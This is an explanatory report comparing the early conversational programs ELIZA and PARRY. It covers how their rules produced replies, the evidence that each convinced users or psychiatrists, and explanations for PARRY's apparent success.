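# ELIZA and PARRY: why a simulated paranoid patient seemed more convincing than a simulated therapist

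## The two programs and what it means for one to be convincing

ELIZA and PARRY are two early computer programs that hold typed conversations in English. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published ELIZA in 1966. In its best-known form, it plays a psychotherapist. Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford University, published PARRY with two colleagues in 1971. It plays a hospital patient who thinks the Mafia is out to get him. Neither program understood much of what people typed to it. Both impressed people anyway, and PARRY fooled psychiatrists, while ELIZA has no comparable record. Researchers have argued since the 1970s about how much credit PARRY deserves for that.

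The sample conversation in *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) starts with a user complaining that men are all alike. The program replies, "In what way?" The user types, "They're always bugging us about something or other," and the program prompts for a specific example. When the user answers, "Well, my boyfriend made me come here," ELIZA repeats the clause with the pronouns switched, "Your boyfriend made you come here." The user introduces the boyfriend, as well as the unhappiness and the parents that come up later.

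With PARRY, the person at the keyboard asks the questions. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) reproduces an interview in which a psychiatrist typed "Tell me something about yourself." The program replied, "I went to the track at Bay Meadows a while back." When the psychiatrist asked what happened there, it printed "There's a lot of crooked gambling going on there." The psychiatrist asked why the patient thought so, and the program replied that he worried about gangsters having too much power in the country. Colby had put horses, gambling and gangsters in the program, and the psychiatrist had not mentioned any of them.

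### What the two men wanted

Weizenbaum and Colby knew each other, though their aims differed. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum had introduced them, and in 1963 Weizenbaum thanked Colby in print for advice on SLIP, the set of programming tools he later used to write ELIZA.

Weizenbaum was interested in the people who talk to machines. In 1962 he published a short article called "How to make a computer appear intelligent", about a program that played the board game gomoku. It opens with a sour definition of success in artificial intelligence as the percentage of observers the programmer has fooled, multiplied by the time they needed to catch on. In *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Shrager (2024) argues that ELIZA continued that thought, and that Weizenbaum built it as a platform for studying how people interpret, and misinterpret, a conversational partner. In this reading, the therapist was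 only a demonstration. It was a script called DOCTOR, a separate file of rules telling the program which words to react to and how. Shrager's best evidence is an unpublished outline in Weizenbaum's archive at MIT. It describes experiments, which Weizenbaum never ran, on people who believe that their partner has understood them when the partner has grasped only a fragment of what they said.

Colby wanted to test a theory of mental illness. Psychiatry had plenty of accounts of paranoia, Colby, Weber and Hilf (1971) wrote in *Artificial Paranoia*, but most were too vague to show what evidence would count against them. A program has to be explicit. If psychiatrists interviewed PARRY and could not distinguish its behaviour from a patient's, Colby and his colleagues would call the simulation a success. They compared this to making a hormone in the laboratory. If the synthetic hormone raises blood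 pressure as the natural one does, that indicates the chemist understands the natural hormone's structure. The comparison is generous to PARRY, because a chemist can also check the molecule itself, while a psychiatrist at a keyboard sees only the program's behaviour. Colby and his colleagues did concede that a successful imitation would not establish any single hypothesis built into the program.

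### Teletypes, therapists and paranoid patients

Both programs depended on the teletype, a typewriter wired to a computer that could be in another building. Weizenbaum's users typed a statement, pressed the carriage return twice, and read the reply on the same machine, without hearing a voice or seeing a face. When Colby's group connected a psychiatrist to a human patient, the computer also held each message until the sender had finished it and then typed it out, which hid hesitations, corrections and uneven typing speed. This left only plain text, which was all a program of the period could produce.

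DOCTOR imitates a therapist practising non-directive, or client-centred, therapy, which the American psychologist Carl Rogers developed. The therapist avoids diagnosing, advising or steering, and instead listens and reflects the client's own statements back so that the client can examine them. Weizenbaum pointed out that if a patient mentioned a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answered "Tell me about boats", nobody would conclude that the psychiatrist had never heard of boats. The patient would assume that the request had some purpose. The therapist's role is one of the few in conversation that allow a speaker to act as if he knew almost nothing about the world, so a program with almost no such knowledge can play it. Weizenbaum added that it is the patient who makes the assumption of a purpose, whether or not it is true, and that it preserves the patient's "sense of being heard and understood".

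PARRY simulates a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists call a patient's false belief that others mean to harm him a persecutory delusion. Colby and colleagues called such beliefs malevolence delusions and used "paranoid" for any way of thinking, feeling and acting characterised by them. They defined a delusion as a belief that its holder accepts but other people reject after judging whether he has good grounds for it. They admitted that this measure was not very satisfactory, since one person may consider true what another considers a delusion. Patients often keep such beliefs to themselves, so psychiatrists must then rely on outward signs: suspicion, hostility, sarcasm, rigidity, secretiveness and a habit of avoiding the subject.

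Colby had a sound scientific reason for choosing paranoia, because an imitation can only be tested if the judges agree about the original. Psychiatrists of the time often disagreed about finer diagnoses, but in several studies 80 to 95 per cent of them had agreed on whether a patient was paranoid in the broad sense. Several of the listed signs of paranoia are also ways of not answering a question, which matters for everything that followed.

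### Turing's imitation game

Weizenbaum and Colby both related their programs to a proposal by the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to be worth discussing, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead him, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part. This version is close to what most people now mean by the Turing test, in which the interrogator has to say which respondent is the computer.

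Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the right respondent after five minutes of questioning. This target is modest, since guessing would give 50 per cent, but the test conditions are demanding. The interrogator knows that one of the two respondents is an impostor, chooses his own questions on any subject, and can put the same question to both. None of the early evidence for ELIZA or PARRY meets all of these conditions.

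The idea that a well-chosen weakness can help a machine pass for human is as old as Turing's test. In the sample answers in his paper, the imagined respondent declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, saying "I never could write poetry." Asked to add 34957 to 70764, it takes about thirty seconds and answers 105621, but the correct total is 105721. Turing does not comment on the error, but an interrogator might expect both a refusal and a slip in arithmetic from a person.

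### Three meanings of "convincing"

People who call one of these programs convincing may mean any of three things, and a program can achieve one without the others.

A program can make users feel understood even when they know it is a program. Someone who knows what DOCTOR is may still find that its questions draw out more than a friend's would. Weizenbaum attributed this feeling to the users themselves, who assume that their conversational partner has background knowledge, insight and the ability to reason, and interpret its replies accordingly.

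A program may also lead a judge to mistake it for a person. Because the judge's belief is either true or false, an experimenter can count the errors. Weizenbaum reported in *ELIZA* that some subjects were very hard to convince that the program was not human, and he called this "a striking form of Turing's test". But he did not say how many subjects there were or how many of them were hard to convince, and he went on to ask what experimental design would make such a test more rigorous. Errors were counted for PARRY, and experts who read transcripts identified the program about as often as they would have by guessing.

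Finally, experts may accept a program as a case of the condition it imitates. They then judge whether the replies show paranoia, regardless of who or what produced them. *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1971) describes an experiment of this type, in which judges rated the degree of paranoia in interviews with patients and with versions of the program. Experts can accept a program in this sense while knowing that it is a program, just as a doctor can prescribe a synthetic hormone while knowing that it is synthetic.

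Passing for a person is different from passing for a paranoid person. Of the first 25 psychiatrists to interview PARRY, 23 judged it paranoid. The other two judged it brain-damaged because it handled language so badly. If they really believed they were typing to a brain-damaged man, they took the program for a human being, but not for a paranoid one.

ELIZA is famous mostly because users felt understood, while PARRY is famous because judges could not tell it from a patient and psychiatrists recognised the illness. Calling PARRY more convincing than ELIZA therefore seems to compare them by different standards.

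### Evidence from different tasks and different judges

ELIZA and PARRY are hard to compare because people used them for different purposes. ELIZA's users wanted a listener. They were talking about their own lives, or pretending to, and the program did best when they had been told to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist. PARRY's interviewers were professionals looking for symptoms in someone else, and many of its judges only read interviews that colleagues had conducted. Colby could compare PARRY's transcripts with those of real patients, but Weizenbaum published no comparison of DOCTOR, ELIZA's therapist script, with human therapists. The evidence for PARRY therefore includes percentages, while the evidence for ELIZA is anecdotal and concerns a different kind of success.

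Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, argued that whether a partner understands well enough depends on the purpose of the conversation. A listener may understand only a tenth of what a troubled person says without harming the conversation, but a patient who understands that little of a diagnostic interview ought to have difficulty, unless his diagnosis happens to account for his misunderstandings.

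On 18 September 1972 PARRY, running at Stanford, exchanged messages over the early computer network with a DOCTOR program running at the firm Bolt Beranek and Newman. Cerf (1973) circulated the transcript "for your entertainment" as *PARRY Encounters the DOCTOR*. It shows how different the programs were in manner. PARRY's lines introduce the racetrack, a bookie who did not pay, the underworld and the Mafia, then complain about the repetitive questions and break off with a goodbye. DOCTOR's lines are mostly requests to go on. The transcript also shows how much each program depended on a human partner. With nobody asking it anything specific, PARRY printed "I went to the races" six times. DOCTOR answered "It's clear to me if not to you" with "Do you think its likely that not to I?"

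The transcript is weak evidence of which program is more convincing, because the exchange had no judge. It also didn't involve Weizenbaum's own program. Shrager notes in *PARRY Parries Again* (2026) that the 1972 DOCTOR descended from a separate version that Bernie Cosell had written in another programming language. Both original programs now run again. Lane, Hay and colleagues rebuilt ELIZA from a printout in Weizenbaum's archive, as they describe in *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025), and in April 2026 a group of enthusiasts got PARRY working and pasted messages between the two by hand. A researcher could now test both programs with the same judges and instructions, which nobody did when they were new.

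### Three candidate explanations

The simplest explanation for PARRY's success is that Colby gave it something to say. The patient has a past, a grievance and a fear that he half wants to disclose. The program can take the initiative by bringing up a topic, pressing it or refusing to discuss it, while DOCTOR has almost no such ability. When the patient mentions the Bay Meadows racetrack, he seems to the interviewer like a particular man. If initiative explains PARRY's success, the patient's story should still sustain a conversation after a programmer removes his paranoia, and a therapist program should become more convincing when given a personal history.

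Another explanation is that PARRY seemed convincing because its diagnosis excused its mistakes. When asked in 1972 how the patient liked the hospital, PARRY printed "I don't communicate very much with others." This would look like a failure to follow the question if a healthy man said it, but it seems guarded coming from a paranoid one. Colby and colleagues wrote that a person in the paranoid mode seizes on an alarming word and ignores its context, which they called "of obvious advantage to a program which relies on key-word understanding". When PARRY had no better reply, it would often print the next piece of its story, which made the patient seem to have a one-track mind. The same line can therefore be read as initiative or as cover for a failure. The therapist's professional reserve also excuses DOCTOR's mistakes, so a defender of this explanation has to show that illness excuses more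 mistakes, or worse ones, than reserve does.

The tests may also have been weak. Colby and Hilf did not tell the psychiatrists who conducted the interviews that a program was involved, so they had no reason to set traps. The judges who did know had only short transcripts and could not ask follow-up questions. Colby and Hilf wrote that in an ideal test, judges expert in both psychiatry and computing would do the interviewing themselves, and they expected the 1971 program to fail such a test. If weak tests explain PARRY's success, that success should shrink as the questioning becomes longer and more suspicious. DOCTOR might have done as well if its interviewers had been equally unsuspecting and its transcripts had been mixed with real Rogerian ones.

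## ELIZA, 1964–1967: replies built from the user's own words

DOCTOR has to work with whatever its user types. Weizenbaum published its rules in enough detail that anyone can apply them to a sentence by hand. Doing so quickly shows how little the program does and how much its user adds.

### The program and the script

ELIZA is the program and DOCTOR is one of its scripts. The program finds words, splits sentences and fills in templates, but the script supplies almost all the English. Weizenbaum stressed that a script is data and not part of the program, and by 1966 ELIZA also had scripts in Welsh and German. He named it after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in George Bernard Shaw's *Pygmalion*, because users could teach the program to speak better.

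The 1966 paper printed the DOCTOR script in full but described the program only in words. Other programmers rewrote ELIZA from that description, usually with the therapist included, and people came to use the names ELIZA and DOCTOR interchangeably. The original code was not found until 2021, when Jeff Shrager and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley opened a box of Weizenbaum's papers. Shrager (2021), in *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA*, puts the main program at around 230 lines. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025), who study the archive, count at least five versions of ELIZA from 1965 onwards. They also found scripts for tutoring in mathematics, psychiatric research, discussing a poet's work and parodying Richard Nixon. Most of the famous stories about ELIZA's users involve the DOCTOR script.

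### From a sentence to a reply

A script is mainly a list of keywords, and the longest list Weizenbaum had tried by 1966 held about fifty. A keyword can have a rank, a number giving its priority. It also has one or more decomposition rules, patterns that split a sentence into numbered parts. In these patterns, 0 stands for any number of words, including none. Each decomposition rule has its own reassembly rules, which are templates for the reply. A number in a template shows where to insert the part with that number.

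Given the line "Well, my boyfriend made me come here", the program reads from left to right and looks up each word. At a comma or full stop, it discards what it has read so far if it has found no keyword, or everything that follows if it has found one. "Well" is not a keyword, so the program drops it at the comma. "My" is a keyword of rank 2, and the script also gives it a substitute, so the program changes it to "your". It also changes "me" to "you", although "me" has no rules of its own and does not count as a keyword. The scan ends with one keyword and the text "your boyfriend made you come here".

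The program now tries the decomposition rules for "my" in order. The first, (0 YOUR 0 (/FAMILY) 0), needs a "your" followed at some point by a word that the script labels as a member of the family. The script gives "wife" this label but not "husband" or "boyfriend", so the rule fails. The second, (0 YOUR 0), matches any text containing "your". Part 1 is empty, part 2 is "your" and part 3 is "boyfriend made you come here". The first template is (YOUR 3), so the program prints "Your boyfriend made you come here." It also records which template it has used, so the next sentence that matches the same rule will get the next template, "Why do you say your …". The program uses every template before repeating any.

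When a sentence contains several keywords, ELIZA uses the one with the highest rank. "Men are all alike" contains "are", which has no rank, and "alike", which has rank 10, so the program goes to a list of replies about resemblance and prints the first, "In what way". If it had kept the first keyword it met, it would have replied "Did you think they might not be all alike". The keyword "like" also leads to the resemblance list, so when the user later types "You are like my father in some ways", the program prints the second reply, "What resemblance do you see".

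The part of the published dialogue in which DOCTOR seems to explore the user's family works the same way. The decomposition rule for family words has four templates, which the program prints in the order the script lists them. When the user first mentions her mother, the program replies "Tell me more about your family." She says that her mother takes care of her, and it asks who else in the family does. She answers "My father", and it prints "Your father". When she mentions him again, it asks what else comes to mind when she thinks of him. To a reader, this looks like a therapist moving from the family to the father. Weizenbaum wrote in 1967 that any continuity a reader perceives in this dialogue is "entirely illusionary", because each reply except the last responds only to the line just before it.

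### When no rule fits

The last reply is the exception because the user's last line, "Bullies", contains no keyword. In such cases ELIZA uses either a short list of replies that would suit almost anything, such as "Please go on" and "What does that suggest to you", or a small memory of replies prepared earlier. Whenever "my" is the highest-ranked keyword in a sentence, the program prepares a second reply from one of four special templates and puts it in a queue. It had done this when the user complained about her boyfriend, so after "Bullies" it printed the oldest reply in the queue, which asked whether this was connected with her boyfriend making her come.

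This is the cleverest moment in the dialogue, since it seems to connect the bullies with a boyfriend who pushes the user around. The 1966 paper said only that the program uses its memory when "a certain counting mechanism" is in a particular state. *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* explains from the recovered code that a counter runs repeatedly from 1 to 4, and the program uses the memory only when the counter is at 4. At any other count, the reply to "Bullies" would have been "I am not sure I understand you fully". The program brought up the boyfriend only because that remark was next in the queue. If the user had started by remarking that her foot itched, DOCTOR could have asked whether the bullies had anything to do with that.

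ELIZA could also give an ungrammatical reply when a sentence contained a keyword. Lane and colleagues typed "your foot itches" into their restored ELIZA. The program changed "your" to "my", split off "foot itches" and put it into a template that needed a noun, producing "Why are you concerned over my foot itches". A remark about an oversized spoon produced "What about your own spoon is too big". The program has no grammar rules to detect such mistakes. They had just typed "my foot itches" and received the fluent reply "Why do you say your foot itches". Weizenbaum wrote the templates for "my" to fit a whole clause, but those for "your" take only a noun, so the script works better for users who talk about themselves.

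### What the restored program showed about the published dialogue

By 21 December 2024, Lane and colleagues had the original code running on an emulated IBM 7094 computer, under a restored copy of the time-sharing system Weizenbaum had used. They wrote several missing functions and corrected a one-character error, but 96 per cent of the running code is from the printout. The two early DOCTOR scripts in the printout had no sample conversation to check them against, so the team loaded the script from the 1966 paper, with its misprints corrected, and typed in the user's half of the famous dialogue.

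The replies matched the published ones except in two places. The user's "I'm depressed" produced a string of junk characters until "I'm" was retyped as "I am". "You are like my father in some ways" produced "= DIT", the name of the list of replies about resemblance, instead of a reply from that list. Both failures occurred because the recovered code lacks functions that the paper describes, so the printout must be of a different version from the published one. The old program also crashes on numbers, as in "you are 999 today", a fault that nobody had noticed by reading the code.

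The rules therefore produce ELIZA's half of the dialogue without any editing. Another detail in the code supports this. The user types that DOCTOR is "not very aggressive but I think you don't want me to notice that," and the program replies "What makes you think I am not very aggressive". According to the paper, only a comma or a full stop ends a phrase, so the reply should have included the rest of the sentence. Berry and colleagues found that the code also ends a phrase at "but".

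The user's half of the dialogue is less trustworthy. Berry and Ciston (2024) compared the printed version with archived variants from 1965, some of them edited by hand. In one dated 22 March 1965, the user hopes to get along "with father" and nobody mentions a mother, but in the 1966 paper she hopes to get along "with my mother". The 1965 wording has no "my", so under the published rules it would have drawn "You don't seem quite certain", a reply to the word "perhaps". The published wording starts the run of four replies about the family. Nobody knows whether Weizenbaum changed the line for that reason, and the script was also changing in those months. Berry and Ciston think it likely that he drew on several conversations. A note in *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* goes further and calls the dialogue "almost certainly constructed for the paper", or at least rebuilt from a real conversation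 and heavily cleaned up.

Some real conversations survive. In 1967 three researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital, Gardner Quarton, Michael McGuire and Stephen Lorch, used ELIZA with a different script, YapYap, to study how two people communicate. Printouts of their subjects' sessions later turned up in the papers of the sociologist Harold Garfinkel. A fragment published by the researchers and reproduced by Berry and Ciston is much duller than Weizenbaum's dialogue. The subject reports having been very depressed, and the program asks to hear more about these feelings. When the subject says they usually start on going to work, it replies, "Could you elaborate a little bit." The dialogue in the 1966 paper shows what ELIZA could do with well-chosen sentences, but it is poor evidence of what an ordinary user would have seen.

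### No opinions, no answers and no plans

The published script shows how DOCTOR responds when a user asks for more than a listener. If someone opens a session by asking for an opinion, "What do you think of my boyfriend", the reply is "Your boyfriend", because the keyword "my" outranks "what" and "you". DOCTOR answers accusations with questions. When the user in the published dialogue says that DOCTOR is afraid of her, it asks whether believing that pleases her. Other remarks about the therapist can prompt "We were discussing you – not me". The line suits a therapist, and Weizenbaum wrote it in advance for any sentence containing "you" that the more specific rules failed to match.

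DOCTOR also deflects questions about itself. "Are you a computer" gets "Do computers worry you", with no question mark in the user's input because the MIT system treated one as an instruction to delete the line. Weizenbaum gave the words "computer" and "machine" rank 50, far above anything else in the script, so the subject most likely to expose the program overrides whatever else the sentence contains. Asked its name, DOCTOR prints "I am not interested in names". Asked again, it prints the second of its two templates, "I've told you before, I don't care about names", which looks like memory and a little irritation. A third question would bring back the first reply.

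The program also cannot pursue a subject. It discards what the user typed as soon as it has replied, except for the queued sentences containing "my". It cannot deliberately return to the subject of the user's father or detect that she has contradicted herself. DOCTOR takes the initiative only in its opening line, "How do you do. Please tell me your problem", which lets the user choose the subject. In a passage of the 1966 paper that Shrager quotes, Weizenbaum hoped that ELIZA would eventually build up a picture of the user's beliefs and use it to detect rationalisations and contradictions.

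### Why a therapist could get away with it

In most conversations these limits would soon expose the program, but a therapist may claim ignorance. In an interview with the writer Pamela McCorduck, quoted by Shrager, Weizenbaum later explained his choice of role by comparing it with talk at a cocktail party, where people often don't follow what they hear but still reply in a way that seems appropriate, and the conversation goes on. He told her "It's not cheating", and thought it was necessary even in serious discussion, because nobody can stop to check how well each remark has been understood.

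The therapist role spared Weizenbaum from storing facts about the world, but the script does contain a few assumptions about people. One is that someone who says "everybody" usually has a particular person in mind, so a good reply is to ask who. Another is that certain words call for sympathy. A user who says they are sad, unhappy, depressed or sick may get the reply "I am sorry to hear you are …". A user who types "I am heartbroken" gets "Is it because you are heartbroken that you came to me", because "heartbroken" is not on the list.

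The user's good will has limits, though. According to Weizenbaum, she keeps her picture of her partner as long as she can reconcile the replies with it. A strange reply may even improve the picture, because she makes up for the program's mistake by inventing a deeper reason for what the partner said. But as her excuses pile up and start to contradict each other, the whole picture can collapse, and she concludes, "He is not, after all, as smart as I thought he was".

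According to Weizenbaum's 1967 paper, new users of DOCTOR were told to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, to pretend they were talking to a real one, and never to leave that role. Weizenbaum admitted that the replies deteriorated remarkably quickly when a user left it. He did not think this was peculiar to machines, since human conversations also break down when one person's assumptions about the other stop being true. DOCTOR's successes are hard to compare with a Turing test because its users had agreed to play along, whereas a Turing test interrogator is trying to catch the machine out.

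### What Weizenbaum meant by understanding

Weizenbaum is now known as a critic of artificial intelligence, but in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* he thought it fair to judge a machine's understanding as he judged a person's, by the purpose of the conversation. He argued that nobody understands anyone else completely, because each listener interprets a remark through beliefs formed over a lifetime, and no two people have lived the same life. To be certain that someone had understood you, you would have to know everything he believed. "There can be no total understanding and no absolutely reliable test" of understanding, he wrote.

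Weizenbaum's example of progress was how the program handled the word "maybe". In a later DOCTOR conversation, the program asks whether something is the real reason, the user types "maybe", and the program takes this as a no and asks for a better reason. A few lines later, when the topic is headaches, it takes "maybe" as a yes. Weizenbaum had attached extra rules to some of the patterns for interpreting the next input if a certain topic had just come up. This was an advance on the 1966 program because a reply could now depend on more than the last line, but someone still had to foresee each topic and write the rules for it.

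Weizenbaum was more troubled by the way DOCTOR hid its failures. He wrote that one of its chief purposes was to keep the conversation going, which it did by concealing its misunderstandings. People do this too, out of politeness, but he thought it could not serve as a general strategy. He had already replaced the original ELIZA with a new program of the same name that could calculate, and he gave it a script that revealed its misunderstandings instead. In one conversation, the user explains how to find the areas of circles and spheres, then asks for the area of a ball with a radius of 10. The program asks whether a ball is a circle, and the user says no. It then asks whether a ball is a sphere, and when the user says yes, it gives the answer, 1256.6359. When it cannot interpret an input, it prints "I didn't understand you".

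Weizenbaum was willing to say that the programs in his 1967 paper had understood what people told them, judged by everyday criteria such as whether a partner asks relevant questions and finally solves the problem. This claim is plausible for the ball problem. It is much less plausible for DOCTOR, which has no problem to solve and can't give a wrong answer, because it never commits itself to anything the patient could check.

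### The secretary and other early users

The best-known evidence that ELIZA affected people is a story about Weizenbaum's secretary, which he told in more than one way. In 1967 he wrote that she had watched him work on the program for a long time and one day asked to try it. "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine," he added. After typing a few sentences, she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" He told the story again in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which Berry and Ciston quote, and drew a much darker lesson from it, that very short exposures to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". In a recording broadcast by the podcast 99% Invisible, he said instead that he had asked her to his office, sat her down at the keyboard, and looked over her shoulder to make sure everything was working.

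The secretary does not mistake the program for a person in any of these versions, and the first rules it out. Wanting privacy does not require a delusion. If she was typing something personal while her employer read over her shoulder, she had a good reason to send him away whether she was writing to a person or a program. Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Down*, raise the related possibility that people may confide in a machine because they know it is one.

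Nobody published the secretary's own account or what she typed. Later writers often confuse her with the "young lady" of the printed dialogue, and Berry and Ciston wondered whether the two women were composites or a running joke at MIT. In August 2024 they added that they now believed, with a high degree of certainty, that they knew the secretary's name. So she probably existed and probably asked Weizenbaum to leave. But the story describes one person on one occasion, and it comes from Weizenbaum, who wrote the program.

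Professional reactions varied. Weizenbaum told McCorduck that many psychiatrists around Cambridge, Massachusetts, became "instant converts" and urged him to develop the program for their work, while those at Massachusetts General Hospital were more cautious. He wrote in 1967 that psychotherapy was not his field. *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* includes a less flattering verdict, recalled by Jeff Barnett, a programmer at SDC, a California research site that also ran ELIZA. Two psychology professors from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) came to see DOCTOR, laughed, and kept saying that it was perfect. One of them finally explained that it was perfect for showing students how not to do Rogerian therapy. This is also an anecdote, written down in 2014, but unlike the secretary, the professors were judging the program as a therapist.

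The tendency to credit a simple program with understanding later became known as the ELIZA effect. Berry and Ciston quote the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who in 1995 defined it as people's susceptibility "to read far more understanding than is warranted into strings of symbols". His definition, like Weizenbaum's talk of delusion, makes the effect sound like a mistake that a more careful person would avoid.

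Garfinkel, who worked with ELIZA in 1967 and 1968, thought the users were doing nothing unusual. He had been running a similar experiment without a computer for years, as Eisenmann and colleagues describe. In the late 1950s he told volunteers they were trying out an alternative to psychotherapy. They asked a counsellor about serious personal problems through a microphone, and the counsellor answered only yes or no, at random. The volunteers still treated the answers as real advice, and often said they had understood immediately what the counsellor meant. If an answer seemed odd, they asked another question to find out what he had in mind. Garfinkel found that this extra work tended to leave people more satisfied with the conversation. He thought every conversation depends on such work, and that ELIZA only left more of it to the user.

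His explanation fits how DOCTOR works better than Weizenbaum's does. A user who reads four template replies as an enquiry about her father is interpreting them as any listener would interpret an ambiguous remark. If people can feel well advised by random answers, her feeling that DOCTOR understood her doesn't show how good its rules are.

Some users knew what they were doing. The sociologist Sherry Turkle interviewed and observed people using ELIZA, and the blog Grand Text Auto (2008) summarises her findings. Some worked to keep the illusion going, while others tried to get as much nonsense out of the program as they could. Both groups had to learn something about how it worked, since getting sensible replies requires finding out which sentences produce them.

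## PARRY in 1971: a patient with a story and changing moods

A psychiatrist asks a new patient about his age, his work, and how he came to be in hospital. DOCTOR could turn such questions back on the user, but a patient who did this every time would leave the psychiatrist with little to diagnose. Colby's program therefore needed a life story and rules for when to talk about it and when to refuse.

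### The invented patient

Colby and colleagues invented the patient that PARRY simulates. He is a single, 28-year-old post office clerk who lives alone, has no siblings and seldom sees his parents. He likes films and horse racing, and has gambled heavily at the track and through bookies. He is sensitive about sex and about his looks, family, religion and education.

A few months before the interview, PARRY's simulated patient accused a bookie of not paying out on a bet and beat him up. It occurred to the patient afterwards that bookies pay the underworld for protection, and that this one might have him hurt or killed in revenge. He is eager to tell the story, but only to a listener who seems interested and harmless, so he drops hints and waits to see how the interviewer responds.

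The plot suits an interview because every step invites an obvious question from the psychiatrist (Why not? What did you do about it?), and the programmers could write the answers in advance. The story is also partly reasonable, since a man who has beaten up a bookie may well worry about the bookie's friends. The stranger beliefs come later, when he says that the Mafia spies on him and wants to frame him with false evidence.

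Some details of the patient's story changed over time, but the horses, the bookie and the Mafia remained. The patient was named Frank Smith in 1971 and Harold Smith in the interview that Colby and Hilf printed in 1972. In a draft book chapter, *A Symbol-Processing Theory of the Paranoid Mode* (1973), he is a Protestant stock clerk at the Sears department store.

### From a remark to a reply

The interviewer types one sentence at a time. The program compares each sentence with stored word patterns and classifies it as malevolent, benevolent or neutral.

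Colby and Hilf counted a remark as malevolent if it carried mental harm or a physical threat. Mental harm included humiliation, either open ("You are mentally ill") or implied ("How is your sex life?"), and attempts to control the patient ("You belong in a hospital"). "We will give you electric shock" was a direct physical threat. "Does the Mafia know you are here?" also counted as a physical threat, because someone else might attack the patient. Benevolent remarks, such as "I would like to help you", showed goodwill or belief, and all other remarks were neutral. Several of the malevolent examples are things a psychiatrist might ask in any first interview. Colby called this way of taking harmless remarks as hostile the paranoid mode.

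The program then adjusts three affect variables, numbers that stand for fear, anger and mistrust. Mental harm raises anger, a physical threat raises fear, and a rise in either raises mistrust. All three normally fall after a benevolent or neutral remark.

The levels of fear and anger determine the program's strategy. If fear is high, the program withdraws by answering a question with a suspicious question, changing the subject or ending the interview. If anger is high and fear is not, it ignores what the interviewer has said and attacks him. If neither is high, it tries to give a reasonable answer. *A Symbol-Processing Theory of the Paranoid Mode* explains that retribution is meant to drive the other person away, while withdrawal takes the patient out of that person's reach.

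Finally, the program picks a reply from a list that fits the strategy. "Do you know what you are doing?" comes from the list of hostile counterattacks. The programmers wrote almost all the replies beforehand as complete sentences. In a few suspicious or leading questions, the program inserts the topic into a gap, much as ELIZA does. "Why are you interested in my looks?" is probably one of these.

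The program classifies a sentence by running searches in a fixed order, without first assessing the sentence as a whole. It looks first for a suggestion that the patient is mentally ill, then for the Mafia and related words, then for a sensitive subject, then for milder topics connected with the Mafia, and then for remarks about the two speakers, such as "You seem afraid of me". A match in any of these searches can interrupt whatever the interviewer and the patient were discussing.

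Colby described the search for insults in *The Processes of the Model* (1973), a draft chapter that he marked as a description of the first PARRY. The program looks for the word "you" together with any word from a list of terms for abnormality. It correctly treats "You are delusional" as an insult, but it would also treat a psychiatrist's question "Do you think I am paranoid?" as one.

Other patterns are more precise. PARRY treats "you work" and "your occupation" as the same subject, and it uses word order to tell "I believe you" from "I believe you are afraid". But it cannot detect the boundary between parts of a compound sentence, so it may connect a topic in the first half with a question in the second. Colby and colleagues wrote that the patient appears to have "extraordinary linguistic ability" if the connection happens to make sense, and appears inattentive if it doesn't.

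### An insult and a friendly remark in numbers

Each affect variable runs from 0 to 20. Colby and colleagues wrote the rule for a rise in anger or fear as a fraction of the distance still left to the maximum. If *r* is that fraction,

new anger = old anger + *r* × (20 − old anger).

Mistrust rises with either of the other two, at half the rate:

new mistrust = old mistrust + 0.5 × *r* × (20 − old mistrust).

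Mistrust also has a minimum, which rises by the same kind of rule, with 0.1 in place of 0.5. In both mistrust formulas, the printed paper has "VAR" where this report uses *r*. "VAR" presumably means the fraction, because if it meant the level of anger, an anger of 10 would raise mistrust from 0 to 100 on a scale that stops at 20.

The 1971 paper gives no value of *r* for an insult. The draft *The Processes of the Model* gives 0.5 for an insulting statement and 0.3 for an insulting question, which Colby treated as milder. The draft applies these fractions to anger's "current value" instead of the remaining distance, so an insult could not raise anger from 0. With the draft's fractions in the 1971 rule, and every variable starting at 0, an interview might run as follows.

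| Interviewer's remark | Anger | Mistrust | Floor of mistrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start of interview) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "You are delusional." | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| "I would like to help you." | 9 | 4.95 | 1 |
| "You need treatment." | 14.5 | 8.71 | 1.95 |
| Ten more friendly remarks | 4.5 | 8.21 | 1.95 |

These figures are based on the assumption that none of the mood levels falls during an exchange that contains an insult. They also understate mistrust, because in 1971 a suggestion that the patient was ill also raised fear, by an amount Colby and colleagues did not state.

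The first insult adds 10 points of anger and the second only 5.5, because less of the scale is left. A friendly remark has the same effect as a neutral question: the variables fall by the ordinary amount for one exchange, which is 1 for anger, 0.3 for fear and 0.05 for mistrust. Ten friendly remarks therefore remove most of the anger but barely reduce the mistrust, which would need about 125 more to reach its floor. That floor never comes down, so an interviewer who has once frightened or insulted the patient can't fully regain his trust.

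The program may start an interview with mistrust at 15. Above a certain level of mistrust, a compliment raises anger, as if the patient thought the interviewer was trying to pacify him. Mistrust also affects how the program interprets ambiguous words. "Bug" might mean an insect, an annoyance or a hidden microphone, and the program treats such a word as a reference to the conspiracy only when mistrust has passed a threshold. This part of the 1971 design comes closest to a theory of paranoia, because the same word can be threatening or harmless depending on how the interview has gone.

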